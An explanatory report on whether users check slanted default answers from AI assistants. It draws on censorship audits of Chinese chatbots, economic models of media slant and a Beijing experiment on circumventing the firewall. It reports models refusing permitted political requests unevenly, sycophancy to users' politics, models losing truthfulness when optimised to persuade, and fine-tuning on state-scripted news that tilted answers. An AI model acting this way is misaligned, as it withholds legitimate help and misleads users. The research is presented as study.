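# Do users seek correction when an AI assistant's default answer is slanted?

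## What is a slanted default answer, and what counts as seeking correction?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek usually replies to a question with a single answer in prose, whereas a search engine lists links. Mainland China alone had more than 600 million users of such systems as of 2024, across 188 government-approved providers, according to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. When an answer is slanted, it seems easy for users to check it against a newspaper, a search engine or a rival assistant. How many do so, and what the rest come to believe, are empirical questions.

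*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports one such answer, which a Chinese-built model gave when asked about internet censorship in China. According to the calm, fluent reply, the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" to "create a clean space". The reply did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, which most outsiders would expect to read about first. Someone in Europe could put the same question to a search engine and be reading about the firewall within seconds, but nothing in the answer gives them a reason to search.

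That reply is a default answer, meaning the one an assistant gives when the user hasn't asked for a particular viewpoint. Someone who asks for the best case against a carbon tax wants a one-sided answer, so the reply they get isn't a default answer. Under US federal guidance, models should likewise be neutral by default but may take a side when the user asks, as long as the bias is clear, as freesystems explains in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*.

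### The forms of slant

Slant is a systematic tilt in an answer towards one side. It can enter by false statement, framing, choice of sources, omission or refusal.

A false statement is the crudest form of slant. In Pan and Xu's audit, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

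Framing changes how the facts sound. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes it as loaded contrast or "asymmetric hedging", in which only one side's claims are qualified with doubts. A question about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng drew a reply of roughly this kind, which said that no official information in China indicated that he was one and that China is a country ruled by law.

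The answer about internet censorship is slanted by omission, and every sentence in such an answer can be true. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several forms of this slant, including cherry-picking facts, leaving out background, and describing a policy's drawbacks but not its benefits.

An assistant's answer depends on sources chosen before it starts writing, either the web pages it retrieves or, when it answers from memory, its training text. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment from *Nature* on the effect of training text. Researchers took Llama 2, a Meta model with little or no Chinese state media in its training data, and trained it further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the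 original nearly 80% of the time. A reader of those answers could not trace the slant to its source.

Refusals are slanted when a model refuses requests about some subjects more often than similar requests about others. In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for politically critical material. On average, they refused 34% of requests about countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about countries that do not. Individual models differed widely. Osmonbekov reports that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump.

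### How often: the audit of Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four from Chinese developers and five from American ones, 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%.

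Pan and Xu also counted "completely inaccurate" answers, which fail to convey the key components of the correct one. The rate was about 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and 6% to 10% for the American ones. The evidence for this gap is much weaker than for the gap in refusals. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, are within the American range, and neither differs significantly from GPT-3.5 in the regression in the paper's supplement. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot account for most of the difference. The audit also probably undercounts subtler omissions, because its criterion is lenient. An answer about the reporter Gao Yu passes if it identifies her as a journalist and mentions her arrest, even if it omits what she wrote and why the authorities arrested her.

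Pan and Xu think government regulation probably causes the refusal gap, though they say an observational comparison cannot prove it. The gap shrinks on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against a general difference in quality as the explanation, and the choice of Chinese or English matters less than where the developer is based.

Pan and Xu tested models that are now old, seven of them in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, covers four Chinese models tested in April 2026 with questions about 37 countries and territories. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. Kimi did something like this in about a third of its answers on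 sensitive topics and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter; Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 did it much less in English. Across the ten worst topics, the rate was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin. The test ran each question only once in each language, through a third-party service, and used another AI model as the grader, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

### Why a refusal shows and an omission does not

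When an assistant refuses to answer, the user knows that the answer is missing and has a reason to look elsewhere. They may not know why it refused, and Pan and Xu point out that an apology or an excuse makes censorship less obvious than a blocked page does. When an assistant answers but omits something, the answer seems complete, so the user doesn't have that reason to look elsewhere.

Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese chat services in March 2025 and found that they withheld content both visibly and invisibly. In some cases, a service displayed part or all of a response and then replaced it with an error message, which is hard to miss. In others, search references reached the user's computer but never appeared in the browser. The researchers saw these references only because they had intercepted the traffic.

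People are poor at noticing this kind of gap, as Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) showed in *The illusion of information adequacy*. They gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school that was running out of water and might merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging and three for staying separate, while everyone else read only one side's three. Those who read one side rated their information as adequate as the control group rated theirs, and they were more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Reading only one side raised or lowered the share who favoured merging by about 33 percentage points, depending on the side.

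When the researchers gave some of these participants the missing half, their support for merging ended up close to the control group's, so the omitted arguments still persuaded people who received them. But a user with a slanted answer would have to suspect that something was missing and look for it, which these participants did not have to do. Participants also rated their curiosity about a second article at 70 out of 100 on average, but that doesn't show they would have read one. The school was also fictional, and few people have existing loyalties about school mergers.

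### Slant, error and the disputed benchmark

Slanted answers favor the same side each time, whereas random errors favor one party in one answer and its rival in another, so they roughly cancel over many answers. A user who checks an answer by asking the same assistant again is therefore less likely to notice a slant, which tends to recur, than a random error, which often changes on the second attempt.

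It can be impossible to tell from a single answer whether it is slanted or simply mistaken. The answer that called Liu Xiaobo Japanese might be a fabrication of the kind any 2023 model occasionally produced. Only a pattern across many questions would suggest a slant, and an ordinary user sees one answer.

An answer can be slanted without anyone intending it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed in July 2026 that steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can amount to deception, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked in reply how the agency would distinguish a mistake from wilful manipulation. That distinction matters much more to a court than to someone who has just read the answer and believed it.

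The harder problem is that an answer can only be slanted compared with something. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) points out that when every claim in an answer is true, a fact-check will not reveal the bias, so one has to compare the facts chosen with others the answer could have included. That comparison is easy for Gao Yu's arrest, but people disagree about what an unslanted answer on immigration or policing would be.

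Estimates of political bias in OpenAI's products differ widely. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in June 2026, reports a test for *The Washington Post*. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time in that test, while Google's Gemini argued both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Much of the gap arises because OpenAI sampled all its traffic, where politically slanted queries are rare, while the *Post* asked only political questions and looked at short answers. Some of it comes from how bias is defined. OpenAI grades against its own published rules for model behaviour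 and counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", but people disagree about which topics those are.

Nobody offers a neutral judge of whether an answer is slanted. The FTC acknowledges in its draft that the line "may be difficult to draw", and Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) cite that phrase in *Comments of TechFreedom* to argue that government should not draw it. Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two coauthors rely on users' own ratings. Experiments on the effects of slant mostly avoid the problem, because the researchers add the slant themselves and can compare the result with the unaltered version.

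### The steps to correction

Correction-seeking is any step a user takes to test or replace an answer: opening a source, searching, asking another assistant, or challenging the first one. It sits in the middle of a longer sequence. For easy access to undo a slant, and for the provider to feel it, a user has to

1. notice a problem, or at least suspect one;
2. want a better answer enough to spend the effort;
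3. look;
4. find something better;
5. change their mind;
6. complain to the provider, or leave.

Losses compound across the steps. If, for illustration, 60% of the people who reach each step got past it, about 8% would complete the first five and hold a corrected belief, and under 5% would go on to give the provider any reason to care. Real users can skip steps. Some check everything out of habit, and some come across the missing facts in a newspaper without having doubted the assistant.

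The fourth step is easy to underrate, because a second assistant may lean the same way as the first. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in the *Post*'s test, even Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as an antidote to "woke" chatbots, gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones. Each later question tests one or more of these steps.

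### Two expectations

Some expect easy access to other sources to limit slant. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that enough competition among chatbots and between chatbots and other outlets can mitigate bias and misinformation, making some proposed regulation unnecessary or even harmful. Zhang acknowledges that markets can fail and wants separate rules for privacy and copyright. The digital-rights group EFF likewise urges the FTC to promote competition and not to define bias.

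The other camp expects users to believe default answers anyway. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* calls assistants "de facto default options" that could shape how people understand political conflict. Pan and Xu worry most about less informed users. People who already know about a banned topic may ask about it largely to test the system, whereas people who ask to learn have little to compare the answer with. An experiment at the University of Washington gives the worry some support. Both Democrats and Republicans leaned towards the views of whichever biased chatbot they had talked with.

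Both camps can accept that alternatives exist, at least in countries that do not block them. They disagree about how many people use the alternatives and how many must use them to worry a provider. If one user in ten checks every answer and the other nine check none, the camps could both be right, because the one who checks might be enough to worry a provider without changing what the other nine believe after reading the first answer.

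## Why might cheap alternatives discipline a slanted source, and why might they not?

A newspaper that slants its reports and a shop that overcharges both have customers who could go elsewhere. Long before chatbots, economists studied how many of those customers have to leave before the newspaper reduces its slant or the shop lowers its prices.

In the simplest model in *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005), readers want only information and dislike slant. Even a monopoly newspaper then reports the news without slant, because slant would lower the price readers are willing to pay. Readers don't have to seek correction, and competition only lowers the price of the newspaper. But these readers know how slanted a newspaper is when they decide whether to buy it, while most users of an AI assistant don't know how slanted its answers are.

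### Reputation and feedback

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, consider readers who want the truth but can't tell a good outlet from a mediocre one. These readers judge an outlet by its reports, and they take a report that matches what they already think as a sign of quality. This is reasonable, since good outlets usually confirm things that are probably true. But it gives a mediocre outlet a reason to slant its reports toward what readers expect.

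In a made-up example, readers think it 70% likely that a tax cut raised employment. An excellent outlet always finds out the truth, an ordinary one does so 80% of the time, and readers think an outlet is equally likely to be either kind. An ordinary outlet's reporters conclude that the tax cut failed. If the outlet prints that, readers who assume it is honest put the chance that it is excellent at 44%. If it prints that the tax cut worked, they put the chance at 53%. If nobody learns the truth, the outlet improves its reputation by printing what readers expected.

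If the truth always comes out later, a wrong report proves that the outlet is ordinary, while a correct one raises the chance that it is excellent to 56%. Given its reporters' evidence and the initial 70%, there is a 63% chance that the tax cut failed. The honest report therefore gives the outlet an average rating of 35%, compared with 20% for the flattering one. With these numbers, honesty leads to a higher average rating if the truth comes out in more than about 38% of cases.

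Competing outlets reduce slant in this model partly by giving readers feedback about the truth, since a newspaper that misreports a story risks exposure by another that reports it correctly. According to Chen and Yang's (2018) summary of the result in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, outlets are more likely to slant towards readers' expectations when readers learn little about the truth. This suggests that feedback would discipline an AI assistant well on computer code, which users can test by running it, but much less on the causes of a war.

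Readers can also protect themselves by discounting a source they know to be biased. If a party newspaper praises every budget its party passes, readers learn nothing from its praise but a lot from its criticism. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, cite a theoretical result that rational, sceptical audiences push persuaders to provide useful information, but persuaders can manipulate naive ones. There is some evidence that people do discount. Chen and Yang cite a study in which American voters gave less weight to biased outlets. But the Chinese students in their own experiment could not fully correct for censorship, even though they knew something about it.

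Discounting requires some idea of which way a source leans and how far, and it can't supply the facts that the source left out.

### Can a careful minority protect everyone else?

Perhaps most people needn't be sceptical. *A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) describes a model from *Bargains and Ripoffs* (Salop and Stiglitz, 1977) in which some shoppers know every price in the market and others know none. The informed shoppers always go to a cheap store. A store that can't tell the two groups apart must offer both the same price, so a price cut meant to attract the informed also benefits the uninformed.

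Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, apply this argument to consumer law. They conclude that regulators should ask whether enough people compare offers to keep the market competitive, rather than whether the typical consumer is well informed. There was already disagreement about how many people are enough. US Senator Paul Douglas thought that 10% of borrowers could keep the credit market competitive, while a national commission wanted between a third and a half to know the interest rates. Schwartz and Wilde point out that neither Douglas nor the commission justified their figure.

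Varian's own model is less encouraging than the senator's answer. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out a version in which a share σ of customers buy from the cheapest seller and the rest pick a seller at random. Total industry profit is then (1 − σ) times what a monopolist would earn. Customers who compare prices therefore protect those who don't, but only in proportion to their share of all customers. If one customer in ten compares prices, sellers keep 90% of the monopoly profit.

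More sellers don't necessarily help either. With σ fixed, adding sellers lowers the price careful shoppers pay but raises the average price careless ones pay, because each seller becomes less likely to win the careful shoppers and concentrates on customers who will buy from it anyway. If people can choose whether to compare, the wider price gap may persuade more of them to do so, and everyone can gain. But some people will always rely on others to compare. In Armstrong's example, a price cap meant to protect those people removes the reason to compare, and everyone ends up paying the cap, which is more than most paid before.

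*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) describes firms that build services on AI models and serve some users who lose a lot from a false answer and others who lose little. In its numerical example, paying for a more reliable AI model becomes worthwhile once the high-stakes users make up about 26% of the market. The example concerns factual errors, which those users have good reason to care about, but they may not mind slant.

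Even a small search cost can prevent price competition. Schwartz and Wilde describe models in which every shopper pays something to visit another store and learns its price only on arrival. If all stores charge the same low price, one can raise its price by slightly less than the cost of visiting another store without losing customers. The others can do the same, until they all charge the monopoly price. Competition returns only if a substantial number of shoppers can search at no cost. By analogy, having another assistant a click away may do little to discipline a slanted one unless some people check for pleasure or for a living, as journalists and researchers do.

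The argument carries over from prices to slant only if careful and careless users want the same thing. Everyone prefers a lower price, but a careful conservative and a careless liberal may want an answer about immigration changed in opposite directions.

The seller must also treat everyone alike. Schwartz and Wilde distinguish mass sales, in which a shop knows little about each customer, from individual deals such as new-car sales, in which the seller can assess each buyer and offer careless ones worse terms. An AI assistant serves a mass market but writes each answer for one person. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that, in tests of six leading models, presenting the person asking as a conservative Republican produced a large shift in the political answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a finding by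 Törnberg and Schimmel that models accommodate conservatives more than liberals when the prompt states the user's identity. Careful users may therefore be checking different answers from the ones careless users receive.

These studies show models adapting to people's politics, but not giving worse answers to people who never check, which would be the equivalent of the car dealer's trick. Also, when a company retrains its model after complaints, the model changes for everyone. Personalisation therefore weakens the protection but doesn't necessarily remove it, and the protection is probably strongest for questions that reveal nothing about the user.

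### When readers prefer agreement

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers treat a report that agrees with their beliefs as evidence of the source's quality. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's main model, readers enjoy agreement for its own sake but dislike heavy slant, so a newspaper's best policy is a compromise between the facts and what readers believe. It slants by choosing which facts to report. When unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, for example, one newspaper can warn of a recession and another can report signs of recovery.

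If all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant exactly as much as a monopolist would, and competition only lowers the price. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest coverage of foreign countries as an example.

Competition can make slant worse if readers disagree. In a model where readers' beliefs range from −1 to +1, a monopolist serving all of them slants towards 0. Two competitors slant towards −1.5 and +1.5, further out than any reader, because the more they differ, the less they compete on price. If the facts are at 0 and readers care equally about agreement and slant, the monopolist reports 0 and the competitors report −0.75 and +0.75. Many people use AI assistants for free, so the price motive may be weak there, but a provider that wants people to come back still has a reason to please them.

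*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found something similar in language models. Models optimised to win over customers, voters and social media audiences became less truthful, even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. Users may not object. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, though the two were equally biased in opposite directions. That result fits both explanations, because people might trust agreement or just like it. Better feedback would correct people who mistake agreement for accuracy, but it would do less for people who want agreement anyway.

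Mullainathan and Shleifer do find that divided opinion benefits one kind of reader, the "conscientious reader" who reads both newspapers. If the papers slant in opposite directions, each prints the facts the other omits, so this reader gets all of them. If they slant in the same direction, the reader learns only what the less slanted one prints. People who compare AI assistants face the same problem if the assistants mostly lean the same way, as the *Post*'s test suggests they do.

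*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that a user who consults several AI models, each built to serve somewhat different interests, can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model. The result assumes that some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own, and that the user, like the conscientious reader, consults more than one source.

### Rational ignorance

Some people don't check because being right isn't worth much to them. As Armstrong notes, it can be rational to stay uninformed when information takes effort or money to get. In politics this is called rational ignorance, an idea usually traced to Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $1,000 to the voter. Knowing which result is better then has an expected value to that voter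 of a hundredth of a cent. By contrast, a mistaken belief about a medicine can harm the person who holds it.

The rational ignorance argument holds only if voters count just the benefits to themselves. If the better result is also worth $1,000 to each of 100 million other citizens, the same vote has an expected value of about $10,000, and a public-spirited voter has good reason to get it right. People may also care about being right because of their work, their pride or an argument with a relative. Rational ignorance therefore predicts that people will do a little checking on politics.

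### A rule for when to check

All these considerations fit into a simple rule. It pays to check an answer when

**p × V > c**

where p is the perceived chance that checking will reveal a material error (including a serious omission), V is the value of being right, and c is the cost of checking in time and effort. The figures below are illustrative.

| Question | p | V | p × V | c | Worth checking? |
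|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take these two medicines together? | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | 50¢ | Yes |
| Did the new immigration law reduce crime? | 1% | $2 | 2¢ | 50¢ | No |
| The immigration question, with checking ten times cheaper | 1% | $2 | 2¢ | 5¢ | No |
| The immigration question, when the user suspects slant | 30% | $2 | 60¢ | 50¢ | Yes |

In this example, checking the political answer isn't worthwhile even at a tenth of the cost, but raising p, the user's estimate of the chance of an error, makes it worthwhile at the original cost. Cutting c below 2¢ would also work, perhaps by displaying a second source beside the answer. If V were only 20¢, though, it wouldn't be worth spending 50¢ to check, even for a user certain of an error. For someone who suspects nothing, p is zero, so checking isn't worthwhile at any positive cost. Armstrong's naive shoppers don't compare stores because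 they believe that every store charges the same. Likewise, Chen and Yang found that Beijing students with free access to uncensored news mostly ignored it, apparently because they underestimated its value.

People have little information for estimating p. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) assumes that users may know how well an AI system performs overall but not how reliable it is on the question in front of them. In *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), people start from a stated error rate and revise their estimate of the assistant's reliability each time they learn whether it was right. That works for errors users discover, but a user who reads a hundred smooth answers with undetected omissions will probably conclude that the assistant is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that, in its model, people who expect fewer errors spend less time checking.

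V varies by subject. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of how people treat AI-generated content, uses surveys to assign medicine a stakes score of 0.95 out of 1 and casual explanations 0.20. When the stakes are zero, the simulated user accepts everything.

Easier checking does improve accuracy in some models. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), people can find out a fact for themselves, ask an AI, or ask it and check the answer, and the AI learns from what they write. Checking is worthwhile under the same rule as above. As it gets easier, more people check, they write more accurate text, and the AI improves. Suppose that finding out for oneself uses up 30% of the value of a right answer. Without checking, the AI settles at 70% accuracy. If checking uses up 7%, the AI settles at 90%, and if checking uses up 3.5%, at 95%, as long as enough correct text reaches it to sustain those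 levels. But everyone in this model values a right answer equally, knows how often the AI is wrong, and always discovers an error by checking. Those assumptions are much more realistic for a train timetable than for a slanted account of a protest.

### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Who checks | When | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation (Gentzkow and Shapiro) | Anyone who learns the truth, often without looking for it | Events or rival sources soon reveal the truth | Less slant on verifiable subjects; slant towards users' expectations elsewhere |
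| Careful minority (Salop and Stiglitz) | People who find checking easy or enjoyable | Sources differ enough to reward comparison | Better answers for everyone if all get the same ones; otherwise mainly for those who check |
| Catering (Mullainathan and Shleifer) | A few conscientious readers | They want both sides of a disputed subject | Pressure to agree with users, and more slant if users are divided |
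| Rational ignorance | People with a personal stake | A mistake would cost them health, money or time | Pressure for accuracy on practical questions, little on politics |

The checking rule suggests a way to tell some of these explanations apart. If cost is the obstacle, free access to a better source should be enough to get people to use it. If people underestimate what they would find, free access will do little, but using the source for a while should raise p, and some of them should keep using it afterwards. If they don't care about being right, or prefer agreement, they should stop once nobody is paying or prompting them to use it.

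## What happened when people were given free access to censored news?

In the mid-2010s, China's Great Firewall blocked nine of the world's twenty most visited news websites, including those of the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times*. Getting around it wasn't especially hard, because people could choose from more than a dozen tools, ranging from free to $25 a month. These included virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through a computer abroad. Yet Chen and Yang cite an estimate that only about 3% of China's internet users regularly bought such a tool.

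Perhaps even that small cost put people off, or they feared the authorities, or they didn't think the blocked news was worth having. Chen and Yang ran an experiment to find out which. They gave some students in Beijing free access to the blocked news, and briefly paid some of those students to look at it.

### The experiment

In November 2015, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities, 1,490 of them at one of the most elite in the country. The invitation described a study of students' beliefs in the age of globalisation and did not mention censorship. Because 331 students already used a circumvention tool, the researchers followed them only for comparison. They randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups.

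| Group | Students | Free tool for 18 months | Encouragement for 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouraged control | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The tool was a premium service worth $25 a month. It took less than a minute to set up and then ran by default, so students didn't have to sign in each time. The researchers gave it out as a lottery prize. To disguise their interest in censorship, they also gave 100 students a year of Youku, a Chinese video service similar to Netflix.

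Encouragement, meaning a temporary prompt or payment to use something already available, ran from December 2015 to March 2016. For the first two months, newsletters introduced blocked websites such as the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* and explained that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently. For the next two months, students could take four quizzes and earn $2.50 for each correct answer, which they could find within a couple of minutes on the front page of the *Times*'s Chinese edition. One question was what percentage of China's groundwater was polluted.

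The encouraged control group received the same newsletters and quizzes but had no way to bypass the firewall. Its members ended up with almost the same views as the ordinary control group, which suggests that the newsletters and quizzes alone did not change what students told the researchers.

The tool's server recorded about 1.5 billion clicks on foreign websites, which the researchers used to calculate how long students spent on each kind of site. Students knew about the logging, but it doesn't seem to have inhibited them much, since about 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the tool to view pornography at least once. The logs covered only students who had activated the tool, and they recorded how long someone spent on Google, Facebook, YouTube or Twitter but not what they read there.

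Surveys at the start, after six months and after 18 months measured students' knowledge, attitudes and plans. Students who forecast the economy accurately earned up to $3 extra. Chen and Yang also tested whether students were hiding their politics. They asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The other half saw a list that included a statement about that trust and reported only how many statements they agreed with, which hid their individual answers. About 69% or 70% lacked complete trust under both methods, so students were probably answering candidly. About a quarter of the participants dropped out before the final survey, at similar rates in every group.

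### What students did with free access

Only 55% of the access-only students activated the tool, despite repeated reminders. They had probably seen the messages, because 86% of the students who won a Youku account activated it within a week. More than a quarter of those who activated the tool then made little use of it.

The remaining students used their access a lot, but hardly ever for news. They spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of these active users regularly visited foreign news sites, and the share did not grow over time. Around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution in May 2016, access-only students spent about two minutes on *The New York Times* and encouraged students about nine, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

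The newsletters had little effect on what students read. Once the quizzes began, encouraged students who had activated the tool averaged 5.6 minutes a week on *The New York Times*, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the following year, encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes a week across all students with free access, including those who never activated the tool, and 6.7 minutes among active users.

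In a January 2018 draft, Chen and Yang described the lasting increase as 435% more time on foreign news sites. The starting point was close to zero, so almost any increase would look large as a percentage. The number of minutes is more informative, and it is small, although even paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on the newspaper's website.

Encouraged students read the newspaper most when it carried the most news that Chinese outlets did not. Their reading time rose to 157% above average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, and 180% above average in the week when news broke that Donald Trump had spoken by phone with Taiwan's president. They also began to spend more time on Wikipedia, but they did not start reading a second foreign news site.

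When the free subscriptions ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew, at $4.50 a month for at least three months. Including those who planned to buy a different tool, 52% were likely to keep their access. But nearly 21% of access-only students, who had read almost no foreign news, also intended to keep theirs. Some of the encouraged students were therefore probably paying for access to Google or YouTube as well as news. This makes the browsing logs better evidence of a lasting interest in news than the renewals.

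### What the reading changed

The final survey included seven questions about recent events that the Chinese media had not covered. Encouraged students answered about 0.9 more of these questions correctly than students without the exposure, even though the newsletters and quizzes had not mentioned the events. They did no better on questions about events that the domestic media had covered. They were also 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Almost nobody in any group said they had heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up.

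Encouraged students also rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points (21%) lower on a scale from 0 to 10. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21% among unexposed students. Encouraged students talked about politics more but were no more likely to join protests or vote in local elections. In the 2018 drafts, Chen and Yang combine all the outcomes into one ranking, in which the median encouraged student moved only from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

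Not every change brought students closer to the truth. Encouraged students predicted that the Shanghai stock index would finish 2017 at 3,046, about 317 points below the prediction of unexposed students. It finished at 3,307, so the encouraged students were wrong by about 260 points and the unexposed students by fewer than 60. Encouraged students also became too optimistic about American growth. They clearly knew more about censored events, but on the economy they may have replaced one slant with another. Chen and Yang acknowledge that they have no benchmark for judging whether most of the attitudes are accurate.

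The effects were largest among students who knew least at the start and among those who viewed the government most favourably. Chen and Yang urge caution about these comparisons because they tested many subgroups at once. But if the pattern is real, the few people who seek out blocked news on their own may not be the people it would change most.

Students passed on some of what they learned. If one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford research centre's brief on the published article, reports the same figure. The difference was larger for big stories such as the Panama Papers. Among students with no exposure of their own, 56% of those without an exposed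 roommate knew about the Panama Papers, compared with 78% of those with one.

People who have never heard of an event can't ask about it, so word of mouth depends on the informed roommate bringing it up. That roommate may consider it risky or assume that everyone already knows. But political caution may not be the main obstacle, since Chen and Yang cite an experiment at Harvard in which politically neutral information spread between friends at about the same rate as the censored news.

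### Why they had not looked before

Chen and Yang think many students underestimated what they would find. At the start, they asked students how much more they expected to learn from a foreign report after reading a Chinese one about the same event. Students who already used a circumvention tool expected to learn more than those who didn't. The encouraged students' expectations rose during the experiment, while the control group's stayed low. Encouraged students also became willing to pay about a dollar a month more for uncensored access, an increase of 34%.

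For these students, blocked news seems to have been what economists call an experience good, a product whose quality people can judge only after using it. Newsletters telling them that foreign coverage was different had little effect, but reading it had much more. The newsletters always came before the quizzes, though, so the quizzes may have worked partly because students had already received the newsletters.

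Free access did little, but a short period of use led many students to continue. The checking rule predicts this for people who underestimate p, the chance that looking will reveal something important. Habit could produce much the same pattern of reading, as could procrastination over setting up the tool or a one-off mental effort that students had to make before their first visit. Chen and Yang can't rule these out, but they point out that habit alone would not necessarily change students' opinions of the outlets, and those opinions did change. Students may also have judged foreign news correctly at first and come to overrate it.

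Fear is a less convincing explanation. No Chinese law explicitly regulated the use of VPNs when the experiment began, and the authorities largely left users alone, according to the American Economic Association's article. A $2.50 payment was enough to get students reading, and it would hardly have persuaded someone who expected to be punished. When some participants realised in April 2016 that the government had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's leaders, they spent more time on it.

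This evidence covers students at elite universities who had a premium tool. The researchers had described the tool as secure and popular with businesses, which may have reassured the students. Fear could matter more to people with less protection, or in later years, since a cybersecurity law passed in late 2016 was already a sign that the government might start to regulate VPNs.

### What if everyone had access?

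Chen and Yang used their estimates to simulate giving every student the tool, with the Panama Papers as their example. Free access alone raised the share of students who knew about the leak by only 3 percentage points, from about 65%. Adding the same encouragement raised it to 98%, and it stayed above 90% after the free subscriptions ended. Roughly half of the overall gain came from roommates telling each other.

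The prediction for free access is more secure than the more hopeful ones because it largely extends what the access-only students did. The more hopeful predictions depend on a single, unusually famous story. They also assume that 72% of newly exposed students would pay for access, while only 52% of encouraged students in the experiment renewed or planned to buy another tool. Chen and Yang note that the government would probably respond if millions of people started reading foreign news, but that wider access could also make such reading more acceptable, which would increase the number of readers.

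### When people went looking by themselves

Some people in China have got around the firewall without any researcher paying them. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that the government's block of Instagram in September 2014 led millions of people to acquire VPNs. They used data on millions of actions by individual social media users before and after the block. Many of the new VPN users then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. They had shown little interest in politics before, but they began reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia, following Chinese activists and discussing the protests in Hong Kong.

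Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. When the government interrupts a habit, people find a tool to restore it. The tool also gives them access to everything else the firewall blocks, and some of them end up looking at it. They don't have to be angry about censorship or curious about what the censors are hiding. This differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people want to see it. Under a gateway effect, fewer people use the newly blocked service than before, because some never get a VPN, but more people see material that the government blocked long ago.

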